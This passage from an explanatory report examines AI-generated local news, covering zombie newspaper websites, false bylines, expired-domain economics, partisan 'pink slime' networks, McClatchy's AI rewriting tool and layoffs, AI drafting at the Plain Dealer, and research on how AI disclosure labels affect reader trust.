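According to the site, Difference Media, a Texas business that promotes Christian music, bought the Tidings in 2021. An official there told OPB that the company owned no newspapers. The date may have seemed plausible to local readers. Ashland.news' *AI slop is already invading Oregon's local journalism*, a reprint of OPB's story, changes the year the paper stopped from 2023 to 2021 and explains that its parent company lasted until 2023. Either way, Rosebud still owned the title in 2021.

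Steve Saslow, who had owned Rosebud, asked his lawyers to pursue the site's operators for copyright infringement. He said the lawyers told him the operators were outside the United States, probably in China, and that finding them would be like "pursuing a phantom". He decided not to spend the money. Google removed its ads from some pages after OPB alerted it, but the home page still carried them on 2 December 2024. The site was still adding articles almost every day in January 2025, when Chávez and Haas (2025) returned to the story in *The case of the zombie newspaper in Southern Oregon*.

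### Former staff in Philadelphia and New Jersey

Most of the names on the Tidings site belonged to people who had never worked there, but centraljersey.com in New Jersey used the names of its own former reporters. The site had served several print papers, including the *Princeton Packet*, a weekly founded in 1786. In *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, a report for the Philadelphia news outlet Billy Penn, Binswanger and Comber-Wilen (2026) followed centraljersey.com for months, along with the sites of the *Northeast Times*, the *Lower Bucks Times* and the *South Philly Review*.

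They found at least three journalists on centraljersey.com with recent stories they had not written and photographs of somebody else:

| Journalist | Time since leaving | What appeared under the name in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Bassin | Almost four years | A story about the footballer Lionel Messi |
| Ken Downey Jr. | Almost seven years | Two articles he did not write |
| Andrew Martins | About eight years | A story about a fall in the stock market |

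Downey's biography looked accurate, and the man in the photograph was about his age and wore similar glasses. The page for Mark Rosman, an older white man, showed a younger Black man. A new operator could have inherited the author pages with the site, but somebody must have added or replaced the photographs.

Martins was looking for work in journalism when he discovered the false byline, so an employer checking his record could have found a story he had not written. Most of his real work had vanished from the site, including articles that had won four state press awards. Residents had therefore lost both their local reporters and part of the record of what had happened in their towns.

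False bylines do not prove that a language model wrote the articles. Binswanger and Comber-Wilen say only that the sites may be using AI, while Kennedy (2026), in *How to fight back against AI-generated local news and pink slime*, calls the projects AI-generated. The journalists' complaint is valid either way, because somebody published work under their names without asking them.

### The wrong Enfield

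In November 2026 Press Gazette described a group of AI-generated local news sites that confused British and American places with the same name. One of them, London News North, reported that a school in Enfield would become apartments for older people. *A group of AI-generated local news websites* (Tameez, 2026) quotes Press Gazette's finding that the story seemed to come from *Greenwich Time*, a daily paper in Connecticut. The story was about Enfield, Connecticut, not the London borough.

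Matching on the place name alone would produce this error. Suppose a program searches other outlets' articles for the word "Enfield" and tells a language model to rewrite each match for readers in north London. If 40 articles a week contain the word, 30 about the London Enfield and 10 about the Connecticut town, a quarter of the resulting stories will be about the Connecticut town. The rewriting can then remove clues such as a price in dollars or the name of a neighbouring town.

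Requiring a second word, such as "London", would exclude most of the American articles but also some of the right ones. Readers of a local paper know where they live, so a report in an Enfield paper may never mention London. In this case even the source's name was misleading, since Greenwich is also a London borough. A more reliable safeguard is to record the country where each source is published and reject articles from the wrong one. The operator could also ask the model which Enfield an article is about, and current models should usually get this right if the text contains any clues.

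North London News, a site with a confusingly similar name, attributed a remark about Barnet to a councillor, Rebecca Challice, and credited the quotation to a journalist at "London Borough News". Press Gazette found that this outlet did not exist and that Challice sat on Hertsmere council, in Hertfordshire. Place-name matching cannot explain the invented outlet, which looks like ordinary fabrication by a language model. According to Enfield Dispatch's *How AI is polluting the internet*, the site rewrote local publishers' stories and added false quotations, people and organisations. A resident who recognised the original story might reasonably have assumed the additions were true too.

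### Why an old web address is worth taking

Display advertisements like those on the Tidings site can earn a few dollars for every 1,000 times they appear, according to OPB. At $3 per 1,000 and four advertisements on a page, each page view brings in 1.2 cents. If software rewrites an article for 5 cents, five views cover the cost. A reported story that costs $300 would need 25,000 views, more than the population of Ashland. Nobody outside the operation knows what the Tidings site earned, but it did not need many readers to make a profit.

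An established address can supply those readers through search engines. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page published in 1998, scores a page A by the pages that link to it:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

T₁ to Tₙ are the pages linking to A, C is the number of links on each of them, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. If a city library's page has a score of 2 and contains ten links, one of them to a newspaper, it adds 0.85 × 2/10, or 0.17, to the newspaper's score. The library's link still points to the same address after the newspaper closes. The formula does not include who owns the address, so a new operator benefits from the old links until people remove them or the search engine discounts them.

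Google now uses many other signals, and since March 2024 its spam policies have banned buying expired web addresses mainly to manipulate search rankings with low-value content. That same month, somebody took over Minihane's personal web address, which he had not renewed. The new pages praised his journalism and linked to a service selling essays to school students. Those links could attract customers directly and might also have raised the service's search ranking.

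Operators can also buy a working publication instead of waiting for its address to expire. Press Gazette reported in February 2026 that Clickout Media, a search-marketing agency, had taken over three gaming sites, including *The Escapist*. Up to 20 staff were believed to have lost their jobs. AI writers with fake photographs and biographies replaced them, and the sites began to fill with casino stories. Gambling companies often pay websites for sending them customers, and a website can earn far more this way than from a display advertisement.

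Search traffic would also explain why sites with local names publish so many stories that aren't local. The Messi and stock market stories have no obvious connection to central New Jersey, but people everywhere search for both subjects. The Tidings covered burgers in Portland and homelessness in Eugene, both far from Ashland.

A publisher can prevent some of this cheaply by keeping its web address. Renewing an ordinary address typically costs $10 to $20 a year, so even a bankrupt paper's owner could keep it for a decade for about $200 or less. The owner could also give the address to a library that would preserve the archive. Neither step would help if the owner sells the title to someone who wants only its reputation.

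### Why readers cannot easily tell

A print newspaper stops arriving when it closes, but a newspaper's website can go on looking much as it did before, at the same address and with familiar names on the stories. The usual checks may even reassure a suspicious reader, because Minihane is a real journalist, Downey did work for the Central Jersey papers, and Difference Media is a real company. OPB had to search social media and contact former employers to establish who the Tidings contributors were, which is too much to expect of someone reading a routine local story.

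The people running such a site can be equally hard to identify. In *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’*, Payne (2026) describes a search for whoever was behind the *South Florida Standard* and concludes that such operators can easily stay hidden.

New sites can get some of the same effect from a traditional-sounding name. The *Lexington-Concord Courier* in Massachusetts belongs to Surround Sound Media, which has 175 outlets and 12 employees. Maggie Scales of the *Lexington Observer* found that the *Courier*'s AI-written stories carry the byline "Lexington Concord Courier Staff". The site discloses its use of AI only on its "About" page. Readers could easily take "staff" to mean reporters, especially in a town whose old paper, the *Lexington Minuteman*, has closed.

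Kennedy suggests that digital news outlets consider printing an edition to distinguish themselves from these competitors, though he admits that few can afford it. Ashland.news has tried this, sending a print edition to 17,000 mailboxes in Ashland and neighbouring Talent. It also had around 4,750 newsletter subscribers in late 2024, more than three times as many as the Tidings had when Etling edited it. The reuse of the Tidings name evidently did not stop Ashland.news from building a local audience, although the copied stories still competed with it online.

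### AI content sites and partisan sites

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has published separate counts of AI content sites and of partisan sites posing as local papers. By May 2025 it had identified 1,271 AI-generated news and information sites in 16 languages. NewsGuard counted a site if it published a substantial amount of AI text with little human oversight, looked as if people had written it, and did not clearly disclose that AI had produced the text. The sites did not have to be local or political.

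In June 2024, NewsGuard also counted 1,265 sites posing as local American news outlets for political purposes, compared with 1,213 surviving daily newspapers. The total included 167 sites in a Russian disinformation network, and it covered sites whether or not software wrote their articles. It is close to NewsGuard's count of AI-written sites, but the two can't be added together because one site can meet both definitions. Both counts are too old to show how many such sites exist now.

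Writing in Columbia Journalism Review about Ohio's 2026 election for governor, Kali Bomeli found more than sixty sites that looked like local news outlets but belonged to partisan networks. Bomeli calls such material "pink slime", defined as "partisan content disguised as local journalism". Bomeli identified the networks from business records, web registrations and data on advertisements bought from Meta, and could have missed sites whose owners left no trace in those records. Kennedy notes that such sites have mostly been Republican, but in Ohio both parties had them.

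The difference in purpose affects what might stop these sites. Removing advertisements takes away a content farm's income, as Google partly did with the Tidings. A political network that pays to promote its stories can operate without advertising income, so knowing who funds it would help voters more than removing its advertisements.

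## AI articles and layoffs at McClatchy

McClatchy still owns working newspapers under their old names, including the *Miami Herald*, the *Kansas City Star* and the *Sacramento Bee*. It has 29 dailies in 14 states, according to *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026). Early in 2026 the company gave some of their editors an AI tool that turns a reporter's story into several more. In September it laid off more than 90 journalists and other media workers. This sequence makes McClatchy the clearest case for the view that AI speeds the loss of local reporting. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company was short of money anyway, and a paper that was not using the tool that spring lost more of its staff than two that had tested it early.

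### One story, several versions

The Content Scaling Agent runs on Anthropic's language model Claude. According to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, an editor enters the web address of one or more McClatchy stories, picks up to five target audiences and sets a length between 200 and 1,500 words. The software can then write a bulleted summary, a short video script, or an explainer of 400 to 800 words with phrases chosen to do well on Google. A person is supposed to review each version before publication.

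On 9 April the *Miami Herald* published a story of nearly 1,100 words by Howard Cohen about the supermarket chain Publix, which was considering retiring the scales its customers have used to weigh themselves for decades. Eight days later it published a 212-word bulleted version with a link to the original. The second version contained no new reporting, but it gave the paper another page to sell advertising on. In March Eric Nelson, a vice president of local news, had told staff, "We need more stories and we need more inventory".

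Another version was accurate but nearly useless. A reporter at the *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania had written that a military museum would stay closed for renovation until the following year. What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis* describes how the software rewrote this story for people looking for something to do on Memorial Day weekend, who would learn from it that the museum was still closed.

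McClatchy assured its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026). No language model can guarantee that, even when it only rewrites a text. Several reporters said the tool had added to their workload because they had to check and correct its output.

The tool attracted readers. In April it wrote four of the company's top five articles, What's New in Publishing reports. But McClatchy had begun to lose digital subscribers, and its sites were gaining fewer than 4 million new known users a month, down from 15 million a year earlier. These figures suggest that a popular article can bring in advertising money without persuading anyone to pay for the paper, though they do not show that AI articles drove subscribers away.

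### Bylines and union notice

At the *Centre Daily Times*, an early test newsroom, the AI versions first carried a generic byline. In February McClatchy began putting reporters' names on them, according to The NewsGuild-CWA, the union that represents many of the company's journalists. The newsroom's staff soon formed a union, and in August they won the right to withhold their names from AI-assisted stories.

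The *Sacramento Bee*'s journalists already had that right. TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reports that 31 of the 35 union members there invoked it in a letter on 27 March. The paper complied and credited the AI versions to an editor. Kathy Vetter, the chief of staff for local news, had told a company meeting that McClatchy would use reporters' work whether or not they agreed to the byline, saying "It belongs to us". Nelson said the reporters' names would show "authority" to Google, whose search engine supplied much of the company's traffic.

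Readers of different papers therefore received different information about the same process. The *Herald* labelled its versions "produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter. McClatchy's policy, as published by the *Miami Herald*, promised a clear notice at the beginning and end of any story that AI had substantially affected. But Vetter said that a version might need no label if a reporter had substantially reworked it. On 7 April the company stopped adding the notice automatically to explainers written for Google, so someone had to remember to insert it. That month it also removed the policy from the *Herald*'s website.

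The unions also objected to how McClatchy introduced the tool. Many of their contracts require notice, normally 30 days, before the company brings in new technology. According to Mills Rodrigo (2026), *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*, journalists at the *Bee* learned about the tool when an editor asked one of them to review an AI summary of that journalist's own story. Unions in Miami, Sacramento, Kansas City, Idaho and Washington state filed grievances.

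On 26 May, journalists at the *Idaho Statesman* and four Washington papers went on strike for a day (West, 2026, *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations*). A month later, they ratified a three-year contract that bars McClatchy from using AI to replace staff or reduce their hours. It also requires the company to tell readers when it uses AI-generated content, the public radio station KNKX (2026) reported.

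### The September layoffs

McClatchy announced the layoffs of more than 90 unionised workers at 17 publications on 10 September, when the contract was about ten weeks old. *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (NewsGuild-CWA, 2026) puts the share at 40 percent, while *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close* (Noveck, 2026) puts it at about 30 percent. Ninety people would be 40 percent of 225 members or 30 percent of 300. Neither percentage covers editors outside the union or staff at the company's 13 non-union papers.

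| Newspaper | Jobs cut | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| *Idaho Statesman* | 10 of 18 reporters, 3 of 4 editors | Nine staff left |
| *Miami Herald* and *El Nuevo Herald* | 28, plus 4 frozen posts | No reporter for Miami city hall or Broward County; no staff writers in Spanish |
| *News Tribune*, Tacoma | 5 reporters | No dedicated reporter for city hall, county government or schools |
| *Centre Daily Times* | 3 of 5 news reporters | Lost its education, university and local government reporters |
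| *Bradenton Herald*, Florida | Half the staff | One editor and two reporters left, none covering local government |

The union compiled much of this list and is a party to the dispute, but other reporting confirms the losses in Miami and Tacoma. For Idaho, Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* (2026) counts the ten among 22 union members, a group that probably includes photographers and columnists. The loss is 45 percent of those members and 56 percent of reporters.

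These cuts don't add any counties to Medill's list of news deserts, because all the papers still publish. But at the *Centre Daily Times*, one of the three reporters had been responsible for 34 of the county's 35 municipalities.

### The company's reasons

Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president of local news, explained the decision in a memo to staff. He wrote that the company had maintained its spending on local reporters for five years, believing this would strengthen its relationship with subscribers. It had measured the results and could not continue "where subscriber interest does not support the investment". *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026) reports that the company's analysis found consumer revenue had fallen by 41 percent while spending on local news stayed flat.

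Farmer treats local reporting as a product that should pay for itself through subscriptions. That test can undervalue a city hall reporter, whose work may save residents money whether or not they read it. The rise in local governments' borrowing costs after newspapers close would not appear in McClatchy's accounts.

An unnamed person close to the decision told the New York Times that the layoffs were due to "business performance in some areas", not AI. McClatchy did not answer questions from several outlets about the cuts or its AI plans, but in response to a formal request from the Idaho union, it said the layoffs were not due to an inability to pay wages.

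Two months later, at an online staff meeting on 6 November, McClatchy's executives reported that paid digital subscriptions had fallen by 17 percent in a year and unique visitors by 39 percent. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs*, quotes the chief financial officer, Joe Settineri, who said that debt payments consumed much of the profit and compared them to a home loan: "we have to pay it down or you lose the house". The September and November accounts could both be true, since a company can afford this month's wages and still expect to run short later. The September answer may also have been tactical, because under a 1956 Supreme Court ruling, an American employer that tells a union in bargaining that it cannot afford to pay may have to show the union its accounts.

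McClatchy was cutting jobs long before it used a language model. It announced 1,400 job cuts in June 2008 and another 1,600 in March 2009, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2020. Chatham Asset Management, a New Jersey hedge fund, bought it that year for $312 million and has since cut costs aggressively. In the spring of 2026, executives told staff that McClatchy had 35 more reporting posts than a year earlier. If they were right, its newsrooms were growing while it introduced the AI tool, and the company reversed that growth within a few months.

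### How many articles were AI-generated

Before the layoffs became the main story, Straight Arrow News, where Keierleber then worked, ran articles from the *Miami Herald* and the *Kansas City Star* through a detector made by Originality.ai and published an analysis. Mills Rodrigo reports that the detector flagged up to 20 percent of the articles on the two sites. *Here's How Kansas City Star Slowly Transitions Into AI Slop* (2026), from the local blog Tony's Kansas City, quotes a former *Star* journalist who put that paper's figure at up to 12 percent between June and August. If both numbers come from the same analysis, the 20 percent must be for the *Herald*.

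Both figures are upper estimates, and Keierleber's later account for Nieman Lab came with a warning that detectors are imprecise. Both are higher than the 9 percent that Russell and colleagues found across American newspapers in 2025, but that study used a different detector, so we can't use the gap to measure how far McClatchy is ahead of the industry. Counting articles with McClatchy's own AI labels would give a useful lower limit, since some reworked versions have no label.

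The articles' dates limit this analysis more than the detector's accuracy does. Articles from June to August appeared before the layoffs, and many were probably versions of the reporters' own stories. The analysis shows that McClatchy was publishing a good deal of AI text, but it cannot show whether that text replaced the coverage that ended in September.

### Cause, means or justification

There is little evidence that AI caused the layoffs directly by taking over the reporters' work. The Content Scaling Agent needs a published story to start from, so it cannot cover a council meeting that nobody reported. If a city hall reporter writes four stories a week and an editor makes two AI versions of each, the paper publishes 12 articles a week about city hall. Without the reporter it publishes none, because the eight AI versions are made from the four originals.

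Staff cuts at three papers also count against direct replacement. If the tool had made reporters unnecessary, the largest cuts should have come where editors had used it longest. The *Miami Herald* and the *Centre Daily Times* were among the first to use it. The *Herald* lost about a quarter of its newsroom, and the *Centre Daily Times* lost three of eight people (38 percent). The *Idaho Statesman*, which was not using the tool in April and had a contract limiting AI, lost 13 of 22 reporters and editors (59 percent). Three papers are too few to establish a pattern, and McClatchy may have had other reasons to cut most heavily in Idaho.

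AI may have contributed to the layoffs from outside the newsroom. Straight Arrow's *Frenemies* reports a speech earlier in the year in which Tony Hunter, the chief executive, told staff that changes at Google had reduced web traffic by 40 percent. He attributed half of that to people using AI "answer engines" instead of searching, and the other half to the AI summaries that Google places above its links. The split was his belief, and he has a motive to blame Google, which McClatchy is suing over online advertising. Still, the fall in visitors is large, and a reader who gets the answer from a summary has less reason to open the article. If Hunter is right, AI reduced the papers' income, which would make layoffs more likely even at a chain that never used AI to write anything.

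There is better evidence that McClatchy is using AI to run the company with fewer journalists. In November the chief operating officer, Jeff Dorsey, presented a plan called Project Catalyst, which would automate "non-core as well as core functions" and, he hoped, provide cash to keep the business going. McClatchy has also started four websites, on true crime, the coastal South, camping and college sport. Days after the layoffs in Kansas City, it announced that it had hired three editors for the AI-assisted "Content Innovation Lab", which will supply content for the sites. None of the four is meant to cover a city council. Kristine Sherred, who chairs the Washington union, said in November that the *News Tribune* still had no dedicated city reporter. So part of the money went into other kinds of content, and most of the lost coverage was not restored.

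Earlier in the year, executives told reluctant journalists to accept AI-written articles or lose their jobs. But Farmer's memo attributed the layoffs to weak subscriber interest, and the unnamed person close to the decision denied that they were about AI. McClatchy has good reason to deny a link, because its contract in Idaho and Washington forbids replacing staff with AI, and in Sacramento AI may not lead "directly" to layoffs. Ariane Lange, a *Bee* reporter, told Columbia Journalism Review that the word "directly" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Bryan Clark, a columnist who lost his job at the *Statesman*, said the union would go to arbitration if the company tried to replace the laid-off staff with AI.

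Debt and lost subscribers would probably have led to large cuts in 2026 even without the Content Scaling Agent, but the tool may have affected what management thought it could cut. A chain that can fill its sites with versions of old stories loses less advertising when it publishes fewer new ones, at least for a while. McClatchy has not released the internal budgets that would show whether anyone there made that calculation.

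### Drafting from notes at the Plain Dealer

At the Cleveland *Plain Dealer*, a language model drafts articles from reporters' notes, and staff check the drafts. The byline pairs the reporter's name with "Advance Local Express Desk", and a note at the end discloses the use of AI. *An Ohio Newspaper Has A New Star Writer. It Isn’t Human*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists, lists some of the articles' subjects: an ice carving festival, a medical discovery and a pack of dogs that had been killing chickens.

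Chris Quinn, the editor, says the method has let the paper return to surrounding counties it had neglected. In a February 2026 column, he estimated that it frees an extra working day a week for each reporter. For a team of ten, that would equal two more full-time reporters. The estimate comes from the person who introduced the system, and the gain would be smaller if reporters had to spend much of the saved day correcting drafts, as some at McClatchy say they do.

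The counties were neglected partly because of the paper's own cuts. In April 2020 the *Plain Dealer* laid off 22 newsroom employees and assigned most of the 14 who remained in its unionised newsroom to the area around Cleveland. That newsroom closed within weeks, and a non-union staff under the same owner, Advance, took over the paper. AI drafting may have restored some of the coverage Advance had cut six years earlier, with fewer people than once provided it.

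The new system has increased traffic and unsettled the staff. Quinn's column was about a job applicant who withdrew because of it. One objection is that reporters often discover what they forgot to ask only when they write the story. A model given incomplete notes may produce a smooth draft that hides the gap, and by then the reporter has moved on to the next interview. Even so, this use of AI has an advantage over McClatchy's because it produces nothing until somebody has gone out and gathered facts. Publishing the number of originally reported stories from each county before and after the change would show whether Quinn is right.

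### Shared stories at Reach

The best measurements of how content has changed in surviving papers come from Britain. Simona Bisiani, Martin Moore and two colleagues analysed 27 local newspapers owned by Reach, one of the country's largest publishers. King's College London's summary, *Newspapers at risk of becoming 'zombie' titles as local content disappears* (2026), reports that the share of original content fell from 79.7 to 56.5 percent between 2019 and 2025, and the share of specifically local coverage fell from 66.5 to 51.5 percent.

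The share of original articles can fall without any loss of original reporting. If a paper published 80 original articles and 20 shared ones, then added 41 more shared articles, its original share would drop from 80 to 57 percent. At Reach, however, the amount of original reporting fell as well as its share. The number of original local articles on critical information needs, such as health, politics and crime, fell by half while the total space for news shrank.

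The researchers link the decline mainly to a corporate reorganisation that moved editorial work from local offices to regional and national hubs. National and lifestyle articles were more than seven times as likely as local ones to run in several titles. The decline sped up after 2024, when Reach launched a central content hub and Guten, an AI-assisted tool that rewrites stories for use across its papers. Because the two arrived together, the researchers cannot separate their effects on the acceleration. They also cannot attribute the whole fall since 2019 to AI, because Reach had already been centralising its newsrooms for several years before it had Guten.

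## What readers trust: surveys and labelling experiments

Readers who do not know who wrote a story generally find machine-written news about as credible as a journalist's. When a story is labelled as AI-written, they trust the publisher slightly less, and in surveys only about one person in eight is comfortable with news made entirely by AI. These findings are compatible because people can dislike the idea of AI news without recognising it in a particular article. They suggest that publishers like McClatchy, where many journalists refused to put their names on AI versions of their stories, could lose some trust by labelling those stories honestly. However, most of the experiments used national news or an invented outlet, so the results may not apply to a local paper that readers have known for years.

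### Rating a story without a byline

Researchers isolate the effect of the text by showing one group an automated article and another group a journalist's, without telling either group who wrote it. To isolate the effect of the byline, they give both groups the same article but tell one that a journalist wrote it and the other that software did. *Automated Journalism* (Graefe and Bohlken, 2020) combined 12 experiments of these and similar kinds, with 4,473 participants. The studies appeared between 2017 and 2020, before ChatGPT, and mostly used articles about sport or finance, which suit template systems.

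They expressed each result as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two average ratings by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary:

d = (average for human-written news − average for automated news) / standard deviation

If journalists' stories average 3.6 on a five-point scale, automated ones average 3.1 and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.5. A positive d means readers preferred the journalists' work.

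| What readers rated | Effect of the text, with no byline | Effect of the byline, with the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Quality | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Readability | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The readability figures are too large to take literally. Ratings on a five-point scale, which most of the studies used, often have a standard deviation of about 1. A d of 3.8 would then require averages of roughly 4.9 for the journalists and 1.1 for the software. The researchers collected both standard errors and standard deviations from the studies. Standard errors are much smaller, so mistakenly using one in place of a standard deviation would inflate d, though nothing in the paper confirms that this happened.

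Graefe and Bohlken drew no practical conclusions from the comparisons without a byline, because the journalists' articles may have been better ones. They also pointed out that researchers often measured readability by asking whether a text was "entertaining" or "vivid", which a quarterly earnings report does not need to be.

The credibility result is easier to believe, and an experiment with LLM text had a similar result. In 2024 Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues at the University of Zurich released *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality*, a study of 599 people in Switzerland. Participants read articles written by journalists, rewritten by AI or generated entirely by AI, and rated them before learning which kind they had read. All three kinds received similar ratings for credibility, readability and expertise. After the researchers revealed AI's role,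 people who had read the AI text were more willing than the control group to continue reading, perhaps out of curiosity, but no more willing to read AI-generated news in the future.

Articles that readers rate similarly can differ in accuracy. Russell and colleagues found far more inaccuracies in AI-generated newspaper articles than in human-written ones. An invented quotation can read as smoothly as a real one, and few readers have the meeting transcript to check it against.

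### How much trust a label costs

In a German experiment, Graefe, Haim and colleagues (2016, *Readers' perception of computer-generated news*) asked 986 people to rate a sports article and a finance article, and varied both the real author and the declared one. People gave higher ratings to articles with a journalist's byline, regardless of who had written them. But they found the articles written by software more credible and less readable than those written by journalists.

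*The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (Wang and Huang, 2024) reviewed 30 experiments and found that attributing a story to a machine made it slightly less credible. People rated the news itself no lower overall, but they did rate it lower on social and political topics, which would include much of what a local paper covers.

In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon used articles that HeyWire AI, a California startup, had generated for publication from other outlets' reports. They recruited 1,483 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read one of three articles, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, son of the then US president. The researchers attributed the articles to an invented outlet called Intelligent Press.

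Some participants, chosen at random, saw a label above the story stating that the outlet had used AI to generate it, in words adapted from HeyWire's website. Some saw a list of links to the original reports below the story, and others saw both or neither. All then rated the outlet's trustworthiness from 0 to 10.

The average rating of trust in the publisher was 5.9 without the AI label and 5.5 with it. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small (Cohen's d of about 0.17). If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who saw no label would give the higher rating about 55 percent of the time, ignoring ties. The label made no measurable difference to how accurate or fair people thought the article was.

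The label lowered trust mainly among people who had not seen the list of sources. A company like Prism, whose software also rewrote other outlets' work, could take advantage of this. But a list of links reassures readers even if the article doesn't match the sources, and they would have to open the links to discover, for example, that a robbery took place six years ago.

The label reduced trust most among participants who trusted the news and knew how reporters work, possibly because they had the most trust to lose. It made no difference to the least trusting participants, although the researchers had expected people who distrust journalists to react more favourably to a machine. The sample was younger, better educated and more liberal than the American public, so it is less informative about people who distrust the news.

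The outlet's name may also have hidden part of the effect. Of the participants who saw no label and left a comment, 19 percent still mentioned AI, perhaps because the byline included the word "Intelligent". HeyWire, which sells AI-written news, supplied the articles and prompted the research, but it had little to gain from this result.

Readers may also imagine more automation than took place. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published two experiments on news headlines with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people think it was less accurate, even when it was true or written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. This was largely because people assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision.

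### Ten newsrooms try disclosure

If readers assume that nobody checked the story, a fuller explanation should help. Trusting News, an American organisation that advises journalists on earning trust, tested this with Toff and ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes their reader survey and two experiments.

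For the survey, the newsrooms put disclosures in real stories and invited readers to respond. A journalist had reviewed the AI's work in every case, and most of the disclosures said so. Even so, 42 percent of respondents said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story, 30 percent said more likely, and 28 percent said neither. Trusting News later calls those who trusted the story less a majority, but they were only the largest group.

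People with strong feelings about AI were probably the most likely to respond, so the result may exaggerate how readers in general react. The respondents were 92 percent white, and four in five had at least a bachelor's degree. Thirty percent thought news organisations should never use AI. People under 35 were more likely than those over 55 to say they trusted the story much less, although younger respondents used AI more. More than 40 percent of all respondents who used AI at least weekly said the disclosure increased their trust.

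The survey is the closest of these studies to local news. Six of the ten newsrooms serve an American city, state or region, according to Trusting News's published list of participants. They include the television station KXAN in Austin, the San Diego nonprofit inewsource, and WBEZ, which has the same owner as the Chicago Sun-Times. But Trusting News combined the responses from all ten, so the percentages do not show how local audiences differed from the rest.

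The first experiment again used an invented outlet, with 3,995 participants and four stories the researchers had drafted with AI. Some participants saw no label, and others saw a label stating that the outlet had used no AI. The remaining labels disclosed AI use in increasing detail, first adding how the outlet had used it, then that a person had reviewed the work, and finally why the outlet had chosen to use it.

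Disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents reduced trust by a small but statistically significant amount. Disclosing that it had written the first draft also reduced trust on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. Drafting a story seems a much greater use of AI than transcribing an interview, so these results are a poor guide to which uses readers mind most. Participants had more confidence in the outlet when the labels were more detailed, but they had the most confidence when there was no label or when the label said the outlet had used no AI.

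In the second experiment, 2,008 people read real stories under the names of USA Today and the Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo. The labels disclosed that AI had summarised or translated the story, and linked to the outlet's AI policy. Neither use caused a statistically significant fall in trust, and translation made almost no difference. A known name may protect a publisher, but the researchers had also changed the AI task, the wording and the link since the first experiment, so the results cannot show which change mattered.

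They also varied the label's position. More than 80 percent of participants noticed it at the bottom of the story or beside it, but only 44 percent did when they had to move the cursor over an icon to read it. Trusting News suggests that labels readers have to click on might be a "happy medium". But these labels might damage trust less simply because fewer people see them. CNET dropped this kind of disclosure after its use of AI to draft explainers became public.

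### Subscriptions and reading

A publisher loses money only if lower trust changes what people read or pay for. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with 40 participants that measured decisions as well as opinions. After reading detailed disclosures, participants gave lower trust scores and chose to subscribe less often. A one-line label produced about the same trust scores and subscription rates as no label. Participants checked a story's sources most often when the disclosure was detailed and least often when there was no label.

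The harm from detailed labels seems to contradict Trusting News's first experiment, in which more detail increased confidence. That experiment had about a hundred times as many participants, so its result deserves more weight. Choosing a subscription in a study is also not the same as paying for one. In both studies, publishers were trusted less with a detailed disclosure than with no label. The increase in source-checking is arguably a benefit, since it makes readers more likely to catch mistakes in AI-written stories.

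Nobody seems to have published a field experiment in which a newspaper labelled its AI stories at random and then tracked subscriptions. The closest study is *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), by Filipe Campante and colleagues, who worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German national daily. Randomly chosen readers completed a task that showed them how hard it is to tell AI-generated images from real photographs. This lowered their trust in news, including in the *Süddeutsche*. But their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5 percent immediately afterwards, and five months later the newspaper had kept 1.1 percent more of its subscribers in this group.

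This may be because a reliable source becomes more valuable to people who are worried about fakes. The experiment was about AI images in general, not the newspaper's own use of AI, so an AI label on its stories might well have a different effect. Still, the result is a reason not to treat trust scores as a forecast of sales. The popularity of McClatchy's AI versions also shows that people will read such articles, though some may not have noticed that AI was involved.

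### What people say in surveys

YouGov carried out the latest large survey of opinion on AI in journalism for the Reuters Institute in August and September 2026, with about 2,000 people in each of nine countries. *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) found that 12 percent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 19 percent with AI-made news under some human oversight, and 67 percent with news made entirely by people.

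The previous year's survey covered only six countries and had similar results of 12, 21 and 62 percent. It also asked about news that a journalist produces with help from AI, and 43 percent were comfortable with that, according to Reporterzy.info's *Journalism in the age of AI*. People therefore seem to object less to AI itself than to a journalist having the smaller role. The answers are harder to apply to a newsroom like the Cleveland *Plain Dealer*, where AI drafts articles from reporters' notes, because readers could reasonably think either the journalist or the AI has the smaller role there.

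Many people also doubt that journalists check AI output before publishing it. In the 2025 survey, only 33 percent thought they always or often did, MediaPost reported. The figure was 57 percent among people who strongly trusted news and 19 percent among those who distrusted it. The doubt is reasonable, since CNET's editors had reviewed its AI-drafted explainers and still missed errors.

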